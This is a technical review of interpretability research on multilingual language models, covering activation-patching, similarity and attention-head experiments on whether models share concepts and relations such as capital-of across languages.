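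These results and those of Wu and colleagues can both be true of the same layer. The language part of the additive model keeps a Spanish sentence near the Spanish average, while the meaning part can make it more similar to its Portuguese translation than to an unrelated Portuguese sentence. The comparison with language averages cannot detect this, because averaging thousands of sentences removes most of what is specific to each. Martins and Dunn accept that the middle layers may also contain language-neutral concepts, but their results show that the middle layers of this one small model do not discard the language.

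Marinov, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *When Language Representations Interact*, examined how the language parts relate to each other. They used four Germanic and four Romance languages, which form 28 pairs, and three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. For each pair, they averaged the differences between the output vectors of translated words, which gave a direction such as English-to-French. They then compared these directions with a modified product that corrects for correlations across the vocabulary:

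⟨a, b⟩ = aᵀ Σ⁻¹ b

Here Σ is the covariance matrix of the output vectors. Most pairs of directions with no language in common were nearly at right angles. The researchers point out that this can happen by chance in a space with so many dimensions. The exceptions are therefore more informative, and they followed linguistic similarity. For instance, the Italian-to-Portuguese direction partly separated French texts from Spanish ones. Languages therefore have separable but overlapping representations.

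Marinov and colleagues did not analyse the middle layers, so their findings do not contradict a shared concept space there. But if the overlap extends to those layers, a test between Spanish and Portuguese could succeed partly because their language parts are alike. A successful test between English and Chinese would be stronger evidence for a shared concept or relation.

### Same fact, same relation, different relation

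Translations share their whole meaning, so a high similarity between them does not show whether the languages share the relation, the object or both. Wang and colleagues separated these possibilities by comparing three kinds of prompt pairs, with one prompt in each language:

| Pair | Prompt in one language | Prompt in the other language | What the facts have in common |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same fact | Capital of Canada | Capital of Canada | Subject, relation and object |
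| Same relation | Capital of Canada | Capital of Spain | Relation |
| Different relation | Capital of Canada | Official language of Spain | None of the three |

They used Llama 2 7B in 12 languages and BLOOM 560M in seven, and compared the vectors at the last token. A simplified calculation shows what the differences between the three similarities mean. Suppose that each vector is the sum of four parts: one common to all prompts, one for the relation, one for the object and one for the language. Suppose also that these parts are at right angles to each other, as are the parts for any two different relations, objects or languages. If K, R, O and G are the squared lengths of the four parts and N is their sum, then:

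- same fact: similarity = (K + R + O) / N
- same relation: similarity = (K + R) / N
- different relation: similarity = K / N

Subtracting the different-relation similarity from the same-relation similarity leaves R/N, the share of the vector that represents the relation the same way in both languages. If the model represented capital-of in unrelated directions for English and Spanish, this difference would be zero. Likewise, subtracting the same-relation similarity from the same-fact similarity leaves O/N, the corresponding share for the object. Real vectors do not split this neatly, but the calculation shows why the differences are more informative than the similarities themselves.

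For pairs with the same fact, the similarity reached about 0.8 in the middle layers of both models, even between languages as different as English and Arabic. The three similarities separated in stages:

| Change | Llama 2 7B | BLOOM 560M |
|---|---|---|
| Different-relation similarity drops, while the other two stay close together | About layer 9 | About layer 9 |
| Same-relation similarity begins to drop, while same-fact similarity stays high | Layer 12 | Layer 15 |
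| Same-fact similarity drops | Layer 28 | Layer 19 |

Wang and colleagues interpret these stages as processing the relation, extracting the object and switching language. In Llama 2, between about layers 9 and 12, the last-token representation of a prompt about Canada's capital is nearly as similar to that of a prompt about Spain's capital in another language as it is to that of its own translation. It is less similar to that of a prompt about an official language. At this stage, the representation differs by relation but hardly by country or city.

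Results from the logit lens support the timing of the later stages. Wang and colleagues used it to rank all tokens by probability at each layer, and tracked the correct answer in English and in the language of the prompt. Both answers began to rise in the ranking at about layer 12 in Llama 2 and layer 15 in BLOOM. The English answer began to fall at layer 28 in Llama 2 and layer 19 in BLOOM, while the answer in the prompt's language kept rising.

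The observation at layer 9 comes closest in this section to showing a shared relation. The comparison changes the subject and the object and keeps only the relation, whereas lens readings and translated sentences concern words, answers or whole meanings. The observation also fits Agarwal's patching result that, in English, information about the relation affects the answer well before information about the country does.

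Still, other features of the prompts could produce the same pattern. Prompts about capitals all ask for a city, so the shared part might represent the type of answer rather than the relation. Comparing capitals with birthplaces, which are also often cities, would test this. Some of KLAR's relations have people as subjects and others have countries, so prompts with different relations can also differ in the type of subject. Related languages may also use similar words for a relation, such as "capital" in English and Spanish, so results from pairs like English and Chinese are more convincing.

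The object stage has a similar problem, because Canada and Spain are different subjects with different capitals. Same-relation similarity might therefore drop because information about the subject has reached the last token, before the model has found the object. One could check this with facts that have different subjects but the same object, such as the official languages of Portugal and Brazil. For now, the best evidence for Wang and colleagues' interpretation is that the similarity results agree with those from the lens, which tracks the object itself.

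Even if these checks came out well, they would show only that the model represents the request for a capital similarly in both languages. It might still apply a different relation operator in each. Later layers might also compute the answer from a smaller, language-specific part of the vector and ignore the part that the languages share. Similarity alone cannot rule this out, because it does not show which parts of the vectors affect the answer.

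## Moving a concept from one language into another

To test whether a model uses the similarity between translations when it answers, researchers can move a vector from a run in one language into a run in another. Dumas and colleagues did this with single words, which are a simpler case than facts because they have a meaning to carry over but no relation to apply.

### Activation patching

Activation patching copies a vector from a source prompt into a target prompt. In one example from Dumas and colleagues, the model has to translate the German "Buch" (book) into Italian in the source prompt and the French "citron" (lemon) into Chinese in the target prompt. Each prompt starts with five example translations and ends with an opening quotation mark, after which the model writes its answer.

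1. Run the model on the source prompt and save the residual-stream vector at one token position after layer j.
2. Run the model on the target prompt and, after the same layer, replace the vector at the corresponding position: h_target(j) ← h_source(j).
3. Let the remaining layers finish, and record the probability of each possible answer.
4. Repeat this for every layer and for many pairs of prompts.

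Because the two prompts differ in both concept and output language, there are four possible answers:

| Output | What the copied vector contributed |
|---|---|
| 柠檬 (lemon, in Chinese) | Neither the concept nor the output language |
| "limone" (lemon, in Italian) | The output language only |
| 书 (book, in Chinese) | The concept only |
| "libro" (book, in Italian) | Both |

Dumas and colleagues first patched the last token of the prompt, one layer at a time, in Llama 2 7B, which has 32 layers. They averaged the results over 200 pairs of prompts. When they patched at any layer up to 11, the model's output was still 柠檬. From layer 12 to about layer 16 it was "limone", and after that it was "libro".

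The answer "limone" shows that by layer 12 the last token's vector encodes the instruction to write Italian, but not yet the concept. Later layers add the concept through attention, and in the target prompt it comes from "citron". From about layer 16 the vector also encodes the concept, so copying it replaces both the language and the concept. Fierro and colleagues found the opposite order in factual recall. The two stages are less distinct in Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen 1.5 7B, where "limone" reached a lower probability.

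The early layers needed a separate check, because 柠檬 would also appear if the model had repaired the damage. The researchers took vectors from prompts that contained random words in random languages and no solvable task. Up to layer 11, these vectors did no harm either. In those layers, the final quotation mark seems to indicate only where the answer goes.

One of the four answers, 书, never became likely in this experiment. To produce it, Dumas and colleagues patched the word itself, replacing the vectors at the last token of "citron" with those from the last token of "Buch" at layer j and every later layer. The model then answered 书 with high probability for any starting layer from 0 to 15. Patches that started later failed because information about the original word had already reached the prompt's last token. Since a patch that starts at layer 0 also replaces the vectors at all later layers,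 these results cannot show at which layer the vector for "Buch" becomes usable in another language.

### Averaging a concept over languages

Both the additive and the entangled model can explain why the language model answers 书. Under the additive model, the later layers receive the concept BOOK and express it in Chinese. Under the entangled model, they receive a German-specific representation of BOOK and apply a German-to-Chinese procedure. Dumas and colleagues distinguished between the two by patching in the mean of a concept's vectors from several languages.

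For k languages, the additive model gives

mean = (1/k) Σ [ m(BOOK) + g(Lᵢ) ] = m(BOOK) + (1/k) Σ g(Lᵢ)

Under the additive model, the meaning part keeps its full strength in the mean because it is the same in every term. Only the language parts mix, which should do little harm because the target prompt has already specified Chinese. Under the entangled model, the terms have no common part. The mean contains a German BOOK, a Dutch BOOK and so on, each at 1/k of its strength, so every translation procedure receives a weak version of its own input mixed with inputs meant for the others. Dumas and colleagues therefore expected the mean to work under the additive model and fail under the entangled one.

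They averaged the vectors from five source prompts, with the words to translate in German, Dutch, Chinese, Spanish and Russian. The mean gave 书 a higher probability than the vector from a single language pair did. The researchers compare the effect to a majority vote, because the model may represent a word poorly in one language, and averaging in the other languages then corrects the error.

To test whether averaging helps simply by removing whatever is peculiar to one prompt, Dumas and colleagues averaged over five German-to-Italian prompts with different example words. This did not raise the probability, so the gain came from combining languages. They found the same improvement in Llama 2 70B, Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B, Qwen 1.5 7B and Aya 23 8B.

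In these experiments, the researchers scored only how the answer begins. They also took the source vectors from translation prompts, so the vector at "Buch" could already contain preparations for writing Italian. A further experiment addresses both problems by having the model write a definition. The target prompt lists words with their definitions and ends with a new word. The researchers replaced the new word's vectors with the mean for another concept, then used a separate language model to measure how similar the resulting text was to dictionary definitions of that concept.

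The definitions scored about as well as, or better than, those the model wrote when given the word directly. Vectors from definition prompts worked about as well as vectors from translation prompts, so the concept does not depend on the translation task. But the similarity score is coarse and would probably miss a definition that was slightly wrong.

### Does a working mean require a shared vector?

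Researchers have begun to use concept patching to compare ways of training models, as in *Translated Summary Conditioning for Multilingual Large Language Model Pretraining* (Wang, Vawda and colleagues, 2026), so it matters what a successful patch implies. The derivation that patching succeeds under the additive model is sound, but patching does not have to fail under the entangled model.

Suppose that the vectors for BOOK in k languages have nothing in common, and that the model has a separate procedure for translating each of them into Chinese. Given its own vector at full strength, each procedure adds an amount a to the score of 书, and it ignores the other vectors. If the procedures respond in proportion to their input, the mean gives

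score = k × (a/k) = a

which is exactly the score from a single language. It could even be higher. Llama models rescale each vector to a standard length before attention reads it, and the mean of dissimilar vectors is shorter than the vectors themselves, so rescaling strengthens it. Averaging over contexts in one language would hardly shorten the vector, so this account also predicts the result of the control. The mean therefore counts against an entangled model only if mixing disrupts its procedures, for instance because they need their input to exceed some threshold.

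The choice of languages leaves another gap. One of the five source words was Chinese, the language of the answer, so an entangled model could have relied on that vector alone. The definition experiment closes this gap for English, where none of the source prompts contained English. Körner and colleagues also avoided it when they repeated the translation test on EuroLLM, a model with 1.7 billion parameters. They left out English and both languages of the target prompt, which for translation from French into English left 42 language pairs to average over. For most target pairs, the model translated as accurately from the mean as from the actual word, or more accurately. (Their source languages for Chinese answers still included Cantonese, which shares many written words with Mandarin, so the English and Russian answers are better evidence.)

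Their error analysis shows that part of the improvement comes from removing ambiguity in the source word rather than from better translation. The French "avocat" means both "lawyer" and "avocado", and the model may translate it as "avocado". With the mean, it produces the expected answer, "attorney", because the other languages have separate words for the two meanings. Similarly, the model copied the French "tour" unchanged into English, but wrote "tower" with the mean. The Spanish "mañana" changed from "morning" to "tomorrow", because averaging favours the dominant sense that the languages share. For the rarest words, patching made translations from French and Spanish worse.

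When the patched model was wrong, it more often gave a related word, such as "dress" for "skirt" or "arrow" for "archer", than an unrelated one. A mean can therefore carry an approximate meaning that the model fails to turn into the exact word.

Körner and colleagues also patched in vectors from a task of copying English words. If concepts were essentially English, these vectors should have worked best. But for Chinese and Russian answers, they did no better than the mean of the other languages, and sometimes worse. In the steering experiments of Schut and colleagues, by contrast, English vectors had an advantage. The comparison by Körner and colleagues is uneven, though, because it sets a single English pair against an average over dozens of pairs.

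Another experiment shows why it is informative that these patches work without adjustment. In *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training*, Zhou, Salhan and colleagues (2026) patched between models that were each trained on only one language. They ran an English model on a prompt about one country's capital, then inserted its vector for that country into a German model as it processed a prompt about another country. They checked whether this raised the probability of the first country's capital, which would happen about half the time by chance.

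With unchanged vectors, the probability rose less than half the time. When the researchers applied a rotation they had fitted beforehand on translated sentences, it rose in 85% of cases, compared with 98% when the vector came from the German model itself. Across French, Spanish, Japanese, Chinese and German, the rates with rotation ranged from 66% to 85%.

Two systems can arrange concepts in the same pattern but along different axes, in which case a direct patch between them fails. Within one multilingual model, direct patches succeed, which means its languages use largely the same axes. This is stronger evidence of shared representation than a similar pattern alone, but each vector may still contain some language-specific content.

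Another weakness of a mean as evidence is that no prompt produces it. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) showed that common interventions often create vectors unlike those a model produces on its own. This is harmless if the difference doesn't affect the later layers. But an unusual vector can also produce the expected answer by activating a pathway that the model never uses on ordinary text. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) had already described how replacing only part of a vector can do this.

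Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, tested how easily such pathways could mislead researchers. They planted the pathways in four models and found that a vector's distance from ordinary vectors did not reveal which successes depended on the pathways. A better test was to restrict neurons in later layers to the values they take in ordinary runs and check whether the intervention still worked. In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions depended on unusual neuron activity. In Qwen2.5-7B, about 30% did for one method on one task, although that method deliberately excluded the part of the vector known to matter.

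Their tasks were verb agreement and pronouns, so the rates may differ for translation. Applying the same test to mean-concept patches would show whether the model processes a mean the way it processes an ordinary word.

### Attention heads that copy concepts

To translate "citron", the model has to carry the concept from that word to the end of the prompt. In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) identified attention heads that do this. They used words that split into several tokens, such as "waxwing" ("w", "ax", "wing"). In their prompts, a sequence of random tokens followed by such a word appears twice. Just before the word's second appearance, a head that copies one token at a time should make "w" more likely. A head that copies the whole word should also make "ax" more likely one step later.

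The researchers therefore replaced the first half of the prompt with other random tokens, copied each head's output into this altered prompt, and measured how much the probability of "ax" rose. The heads with the largest effect tended to attend to the end of the earlier word, where a model usually gathers the word's meaning.

Switching off these concept heads in Llama 2 7B made the model worse at translation, synonyms and antonyms, but it could still copy nonsense text. Switching off the heads that copy single tokens had the reverse effect, and the model paraphrased a sentence when asked to repeat it.

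To test whether the concept heads depend on language, Feucht and colleagues patched the outputs of the top 80 (out of 1,024 heads in the model) from a Spanish-to-Italian prompt into a Japanese-to-Chinese one. When the Spanish word meant "child", the model wrote "child" in Chinese, so the patch had transferred the meaning but not the output language.

Other heads affected the output language instead of the concept. These heads contribute most to function vectors, which encode the task the model should perform. When the researchers patched these heads' outputs from a French-to-English prompt into a German-to-Russian one, the model translated the German word into English. In both Llama models, though, the strongest concept head was also the strongest function-vector head, so the two roles are not fully separate.

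Still, these results locate the separation of concept and language in particular components, whereas Dumas and colleagues moved whole vectors. *In-Context Learning Operates as Concept Subspace Learning* (2026) instead narrows the language part down to a subspace of the last token's vector at layer 30 of Llama 3 8B. Exchanging only a 92-dimensional subspace of this 4,096-dimensional vector between prompts switched the output language about two-thirds of the time, while exchanging the rest of the vector never did. This fits the version of the additive model in which language occupies its own subspace.

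However, heads shared across languages do not always produce similar vectors. *Separating Syntax from Language* (2026) describes heads that handle word order during translation. Patching shows that they respond to word order across languages, but their average outputs are no more alike for languages with the same word order than for languages with different orders, so comparing vectors alone would have missed what these heads have in common.

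Concept heads copy something already in the prompt. They could bring the concept POLAND to the end of "La capital de Polonia es", but "Warsaw" does not appear in that sentence. Finding the capital requires another operation, which word translation does not test.

### Does every language pair need its own procedure?

The entangled model requires a separate procedure for each pair of languages, which also has consequences for translating whole sentences. Brinton, Brinkmann and colleagues (2026) propose in *The Interlingua Hypothesis* that models translate by mapping a sentence into a feature space that they also use for tasks within one language, and then generating the translation from that space. An interlingua is an intermediate representation that belongs to neither language.

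If this is right, how well a model translates from S to T should depend on how well it handles S and T separately. The researchers measured translation quality by BLEU, which counts the word sequences a translation shares with a reference translation, and fitted

BLEU(S, T) = β₀ + β_S · skill(S) + β_T · skill(T)

The researchers measured skill in several ways, including the model's score on a multiple-choice knowledge test in each language. This formula explained 73.9% of the variance in Llama 3.1 8B and 51.0% in Aya 23 8B. Adding the product of the two skills raised the Llama figure to 74.1% and left the Aya figure unchanged. When the researchers instead gave each language one value as a source and one as a target, the formula explained 93.2% of the variance in Llama and 87.9% in Aya, so factors specific to a language pair could account for at most 7% and 12%.

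This is weaker evidence than it looks. If a model had a separate procedure for each language pair, and learned each one better the more text it had seen in the two languages, translation quality would still be predictable from its skill in each language.

The experiments on attention heads are more direct. Brinton and colleagues estimated how much each head helped the model prefer the correct translation of its input sentence, across 56 translation directions among eight languages. Several heads ranked among the top 20 in all 56 directions. Switching off the ten most helpful heads for each target language lowered BLEU about twice as much as switching off random heads in the same layers.

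It also weakened the models' preference for correct answers on the knowledge test, as we would expect if the heads are used for more than translation. But on a test of grammar within one language, it had about the same effect as doing this to random heads. The evidence that the heads are shared is therefore clearer for languages than for tasks.

In a third experiment, the researchers trained models further on Xhosa, a language the models handled poorly. They trained one version on Xhosa sentences paired with English translations, and another on unpaired text, 80% of it in Xhosa and the rest in English, French and German. Llama's BLEU score for translating Xhosa into English rose from 16.84 to 24.88 with paired text and to 24.81 with unpaired text. For TinyAya, a 3-billion-parameter model, the gain from unpaired text was 73% as large as the gain from paired text.

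Evidently, once Llama could read Xhosa better, it could translate it using its existing ability to write English, without having to learn from examples of translation. Translating from English into Xhosa was much harder. Llama's score rose from 1.39 to only 4.25 with paired text and 2.49 without. So a model may understand a concept in a language long before it can express it in that language.

Brinton and colleagues do not claim that all translation works this way, and they expect models to combine a shared space with mechanisms specific to translation. Their results still make the purely entangled model hard to defend, because its defenders would have to explain why the same few heads matter in every translation direction.

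### Concepts without a counterpart

Almost all the patching experiments use words that translate easily. The first experiment by Dumas and colleagues used only 41 source concepts and 38 target concepts, all of which can be pictured. Körner and colleagues covered 398 concepts, including abstract ones such as POVERTY, but only nouns. Neither group tested concepts tied to one culture, though Dumas and colleagues mention one, the German "Waldeinsamkeit", the feeling of being alone in the woods and connected to nature.

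*Language Unalignability* (Hsieh and Lian, 2026) argues that some concepts cannot be matched across languages even in principle. Its examples include honorifics, which express respect according to social rank, and words whose meaning lies mainly in how speakers use them in conversation. If this is right, we learn little about the model when a patch fails for such a word, because there is no correct answer for the model to produce.

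The definition test could handle these cases, which the translation test cannot. A researcher could patch the vector for "Waldeinsamkeit" into a Chinese definition prompt and check whether the resulting definition describes the feeling or only a forest.

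## Moving a relation from one language into another

Moving the concept BOOK from German into Chinese does not show whether a model shares relations across languages, because translating a word involves no relation like capital-of. To find out, a researcher has to move the request for a capital from an English prompt into a Spanish one without also moving the country or the English language. This can work only if, at some layer, the vector at the end of the English prompt contains the request but not yet the output language or the answer.

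Fierro, Foroutan and colleagues looked for such a layer in *How Do Multilingual Models Remember?* The first version (2024) covered XGLM and mT5, and the version published in 2025 added EuroLLM. XGLM and EuroLLM are decoder-only models, which use a single stack of layers to process the prompt and generate the answer. mT5 is an encoder-decoder model, in which one stack processes the whole sentence and a second fills the gap in it. At each layer, the researchers copied the last-token vector of an English source prompt into the same layer of a target prompt and recorded the next token the model produced.

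### Three tests

They ran three tests, which differ in what the two prompts have in common:

- English-only test: "The capital of France is" into "The language spoken in Germany is". The relation and the subject differ.
- Same-relation test: "France's capital is" into "La capital de Alemania es". The language and the subject differ.
- Same-subject test: "France's capital is" into "El idioma oficial de Francia es" (the official language of France is). The language and the relation differ.

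Each possible answer shows what the copied vector contributed:

| Test | Answer | What came from the English source prompt |
|---|---|---|
| English-only | German | Nothing that affects the answer |
| English-only | Berlin | The relation |
| English-only | Paris | The object |
| Same-relation | Berlín | Nothing, or only the relation |
| Same-relation | Berlin | The output language, but not the object |
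| Same-relation | París | The object, but not the output language |
| Same-relation | Paris | The object and the output language |
| Same-subject | francés | Nothing that affects the answer |
| Same-subject | París | The relation or the object, but not the output language |
| Same-subject | French | The output language, but not the relation |
| Same-subject | Paris | The output language, with the relation or the object |

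The most important answer is "París" in the same-subject test. The Spanish prompt asks for a language, so the request for a capital must have come from the English prompt. The answer is nevertheless in Spanish, so the output language came from the Spanish prompt. The model has applied a relation it read in English and expressed the result in Spanish. (The researchers counted only pairs in which they could tell the two languages' answers apart.)

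The model could also produce "París" another way. Both prompts are about France, so the copied vector might already contain the answer, PARIS, in a language-neutral form that the later layers would only have to put into Spanish. The same-relation test can rule this out. Its Spanish prompt is about Germany, so "París" could appear only if the vector contained the object without the output language.

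The two tests therefore have to be read together. Suppose that the relation, the output language and the object each reach the last token at a particular layer and stay there. A patch then takes from the English prompt whatever has arrived by that layer, and the later layers supply the rest from the Spanish prompt. For each order of arrival, one can work out how the answer changes as the patch moves from early to late layers:

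| Order of arrival at the last token | Same-relation test | Same-subject test |
|---|---|---|
| Relation, language, object | Berlín → Berlin → Paris | francés → París → Paris |
| Language, relation, object | Berlín → Berlin → Paris | francés → French → Paris |
| Relation, object, language | Berlín → París → Paris | francés → París → Paris |
| Relation and language together, then object | Berlín → Berlin → Paris | francés → Paris |

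Identifying the order requires both tests. If "París" is rare in the same-relation test but common in the same-subject test, only the order in the top row fits.

### Results for XGLM and EuroLLM

In the English-only test on XGLM, which has 32 layers, patches began to produce answers like "Berlin" at layer 13 and answers like "Paris" by layer 22, over roughly 1,000 pairs of prompts. The relation thus reaches the last token about nine layers before the object does. In Agarwal's English patching experiments on other models, the relation also came well before the country.

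In the 2024 version's results for the same-relation test, patches into XGLM produced answers like "Berlin" for 26% of the Ukrainian pairs, 39% of the Spanish, 53% of the Russian and 67% of the Vietnamese. Answers like "París" appeared for 8.8% of the Arabic pairs and at most 2.3% of the pairs in any other language. So the vector contains the output language but not yet the object at some layers, and the object without the output language at hardly any.

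When Fierro and colleagues patched XGLM at a layer between 10 and 20, the probability of the target prompt's own answer, such as "Berlín", barely fell, and for some languages it rose. For those languages, the English request worked better than the one the model had built from the target prompt. The English-only test shows that the vector controls the relation from layer 13, so from that layer on, the probability didn't hold steady merely because the patch did nothing.

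The same-subject test gave the following rates in the 2025 version. "París" stands for any target-language answer to the English prompt's question, and "French" stands for any English answer to the target prompt's question.

| Target language | XGLM: "París" | XGLM: "French" | EuroLLM: "París" | EuroLLM: "French" | mT5: "París" | mT5: "French" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 18.0% | 3.7% | 41.7% | 2.8% | 0.8% | 7.6% |
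| Vietnamese | 9.1% | 6.6% | 3.9% | 8.0% | 1.0% | 12.3% |
| Turkish | 36.4% | 6.0% | 56.9% | 4.5% | 2.9% | 9.3% |
| Russian | 64.8% | 4.1% | 61.7% | 9.3% | 6.3% | 8.9% |
| Ukrainian | 17.1% | 17.1% | 66.0% | 2.3% | 3.7% | 9.0% |
| Korean | 41.3% | 21.7% | 71.4% | 5.1% | 2.4% | 12.1% |
| Arabic | 40.1% | 1.9% | 52.8% | 0.8% | 1.9% | 7.5% |
| All seven, pooled | 29.9% | 5.5% | 53.6% | 4.2% | 2.6% | 9.5% |

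In XGLM and EuroLLM, answers like "París" were five to thirteen times as common as answers like "French". In XGLM, the answers like "París" came mainly from patches at layers 15 to 21, after the relation had arrived and before the object had. Together with the same-relation test, this is evidence that the relation arrives first, then the output language, then the object. It also shows that these models can use a request read in English to answer in Russian, Korean or Arabic. None of these languages shares a script with English, so the result does not depend on similar spelling.

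Some of the rates are based on few pairs. XGLM had only 35 usable Ukrainian pairs and 46 Korean ones, because a pair counted only if the model completed both prompts correctly, each in its own language, and XGLM recalled few facts in Ukrainian or Korean. Its training data contains no Ukrainian. EuroLLM had 347 usable Ukrainian pairs and a rate of 66.0% on them.

Vietnamese is a real exception, with 329 pairs in XGLM and 102 in EuroLLM. It also had the highest rate of English answers in XGLM's same-relation test. The source vectors all come from English prompts, so the difference probably arises in how the later layers combine them with the target prompt. Both results would follow if a Vietnamese prompt had only a weak effect on the output language. The answer would then often switch to English as soon as the copied vector contained any trace of English, leaving few layers at which the request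 could move without the language.

The rates don't estimate how many facts use a shared relation, because a patch can fail when the model goes straight from "francés" to "Paris" or when the mixture of two prompts produces some other word. The table also gives one rate per language without naming a layer, so it seems to count a pair if a patch at any layer produced the answer. The rates also depend on which pairs count as distinguishable. For Spanish in XGLM, the 2024 version found 37 successes among 75 usable pairs (49.3%), while the 2025 version found 51 among 284 (18.0%). The comparison between "París" and "French" is more reliable than either number alone, and it has the same direction in both versions.

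### Why mT5 gives no clear answer

In mT5, neither mixed answer was common in the same-subject test. Across all seven languages combined, the model gave answers like "París" for 2.6% of the pairs and answers like "French" for 9.5%. Japanese, Persian and Hebrew, which had too few facts for a useful test in the other two models, followed the same pattern. For the 85 Japanese pairs, mT5 gave no answers like "París" and 22 like "French".

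In mT5's 24-layer decoder, patches began to transfer the relation at layer 16 and the object at layer 18. Information about the output language reached the last token between about layers 15 and 19. There is therefore almost no layer where the last token contains the relation but not the language, so most patches transfer both or neither.

Fierro and colleagues attribute this to the architecture. A decoder-only model builds its representation of the prompt layer by layer, so the last token has to pick up each piece of information when it becomes available. mT5's decoder can attend to the encoder's finished output at every layer, so it does not need to collect the relation and the language in separate stages.

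The mT5 result leaves open whether the model's relations are specific to each language. The vector might encode the relation and the language in independent parts that arrive together, or in one inseparable representation. To distinguish these possibilities, researchers could exchange only the part that encodes the language, as *In-Context Learning Operates as Concept Subspace Learning* did for translation in Llama 3. The slight lead of "French" over "París" suggests that in mT5 the language sometimes arrives before the relation.

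### Where the last token gets its information

Two further experiments check this order without moving anything between prompts. In causal tracing, the researchers added noise to the subject's tokens, which lowers the probability of the right answer, and then restored one internal state at a time to see how much of the probability returned:

effect of a state = probability with the state restored − probability with the noise

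Earlier work on GPT-2 found that early feedforward updates at the subject's last token were especially important. XGLM showed no such effect in any language, including English, but restoring the whole vector at that token early enough did help in all languages. In mT5, feedforward updates at the subject's first and last tokens mattered throughout the encoder. Within each model, the important places were much the same for every language.

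The other experiment blocked attention from the last token to different parts of the prompt, as Geva and colleagues had done with English-language models. In XGLM, blocking attention to the words outside the subject lowered the probability of the answer by about 80% in the early and middle layers, and by up to 100% for some languages at layers 5 to 10. Blocking attention to the subject had the largest effect around layer 25. Information about the relation thus reaches the last token before information about the subject, as the patching results imply.

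In Arabic and Korean, by contrast, XGLM kept attending to the words outside the subject until the end. This conflicts with the assumption that the model takes in the relation once and then retains it. With a Korean target prompt, the later layers can read the words for "official language" again after the patch has inserted the request for a capital. XGLM's success rates for Korean and Arabic were nonetheless above its average, so the copied request seems to persist even when the model can reread the original one.

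Similar locations are weaker evidence than a successful patch. Two separate capital-of operations could occupy the same layers and still use different neurons.

### Does the model retrieve the object in a particular language?

Fierro and colleagues conclude that subject and relation are independent of language, and direct evidence supports this. Their claim that object extraction is language-specific is less secure. They infer it from the presence of information about the output language when extraction happens, but a model can hold that information before using it.

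The relation operator R might retrieve the Spanish word directly from the subject. Or R might be the same for all languages and retrieve the concept PARIS, while the last token holds an instruction to answer in Spanish, which only the output step D uses. The same-relation test cannot distinguish these possibilities if the patch is made after the object has arrived. In the second case, the patch moves PARIS together with an instruction to answer in English, so the model answers "Paris" rather than "París", just as it would if it had retrieved the English word directly.

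Other evidence is mixed. When Wendler and colleagues read the middle layers of Llama 2, an English word became probable before the Chinese answer did, which fits a late conversion into the output language. Results from XGLM offer some support for separate retrieval. In English, the eventual answer was the top token of attention updates more often than of feedforward updates, but on average over all the languages it was more often the top token of feedforward updates, with a peak at layer 25. So different components seem to produce the answer in English and in at least some other languages. However, the measure only detects the answer in its final spelling. A feedforward update that turned PARIS into "París" would count as extraction, even if attention had already retrieved the city.

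*Bridge Routing Heads* (2026) examined questions in five languages that require two relations in a row. Copying feedforward activations from a run in one language into a run in another changed the output considerably, but in the late layers it lowered the score of the correct answer in the target language. According to the paper, the stored factual representation points towards the answer's form in the source language. This is evidence that late feedforward activations cannot be moved freely between languages. It does not contradict the transfer of a relation in the middle layers, where the request has reached the last token but the answer has not.

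### Why translation seems to follow another order

In Dumas and colleagues' translation experiments, the output language arrived before the concept, which they describe as the opposite of the order in factual recall. The two orders conflict less than this suggests, because the studies compare different things. The concept in translation is what the model has to express, so its counterpart in recall is the object, which also arrives after the output language. Llama 2 answered "limone" before it answered "libro", and XGLM answers "Berlin" before it answers "Paris".

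The remaining difference is that in recall the relation comes before the output language, while word translation has no step that corresponds to the relation. A translation prompt explicitly names the output language, and its instruction consists of little more than that. In a recall prompt, the relation is the instruction, and the model has to infer the output language from the language of the prompt. The task itself therefore probably accounts for the difference.

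The models could also account for it, since Llama 2 learned mostly from English while XGLM had a more balanced mix. *Separating Syntax from Language* provides a useful check, because it repeats the translation experiment with mGPT, a model trained on a balanced mix, as well as with Aya Expanse and Llama 3. The prompts ask for phrases whose word order differs between languages. In one example, the target prompt asks for "green car" in French, where the noun comes first, and the source prompt asks for "red chair" in Dutch, where the adjective does. As the patch moved to later layers, Llama 3 changed its answer in stages:

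| Patch from layer | Next word | What has changed |
|---|---|---|
| Early layers | voiture (French for "car") | Nothing |
| 14 | verte (French for "green") | Word order |
| 17 | groene (Dutch for "green") | Output language |
| 19 | rode (Dutch for "red") | Concept |

The concept appeared last in all nine combinations of three models and three sentence types. The balanced model therefore follows the same order in translation as the models trained mostly on English, so training data is a poor explanation for the difference between translation and recall. The separate stage for word order is less certain. Its effect was generally modest and was negligible in mGPT, and in Llama 3 the stage coincided with the change of language for one sentence type.

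If this stage exists, it also complicates the idea that the output language is set at one layer. At layer 14, Llama 3 already uses Dutch word order but still writes in French. In the Fierro experiments, "output language" means only the language of the answer's first token. The grammar of a longer answer might be set at different layers.

### English as the only source language

All the source prompts in the Fierro experiments are in English. This matters because Qian and Scherrer found a default towards English in translation. They chose sentences that a model translated well in one direction and badly in another, and copied the last-token vector from the successful run into the failing one. They compared the effect of this patch with three controls: the vector from a different sentence's successful run, the average over all successful runs, and the average difference between successful and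 failing runs. If the controls work just as well, the patch has moved something other than the content of the sentence.

At layer 16 of Gemma 3 4B, where the default appears, all four vectors raised the translation's chrF++ score by 28.5 to 31.8 points. chrF++ measures, on a 100-point scale, how many words and letter sequences a translation shares with a reference. The vector from the right sentence did not have an advantage until layer 17. On a multiple-choice reading test, accuracy with the vector for the right question rose from 22% at layer 16 to 71% at layer 17, while accuracy with a vector from another question never exceeded about 26%, which is close to guessing.

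The same order appeared in all three models they tested:

| What a patch begins to transfer | Gemma 3 4B (34 layers) | Qwen3.5 9B (32 layers) | Llama 3.1 8B (32 layers) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A switch to English | Layer 16 | Layer 18 | Layer 13 |
| The content | Layer 17 | Layer 19 | Layer 14 |
| A particular non-English language | Layer 24 | Layer 28 | Layer 24 |

The separation is least clear in Llama, where the switch to English happens gradually over several layers and the correct sentence already has a small advantage when the switch occurs.

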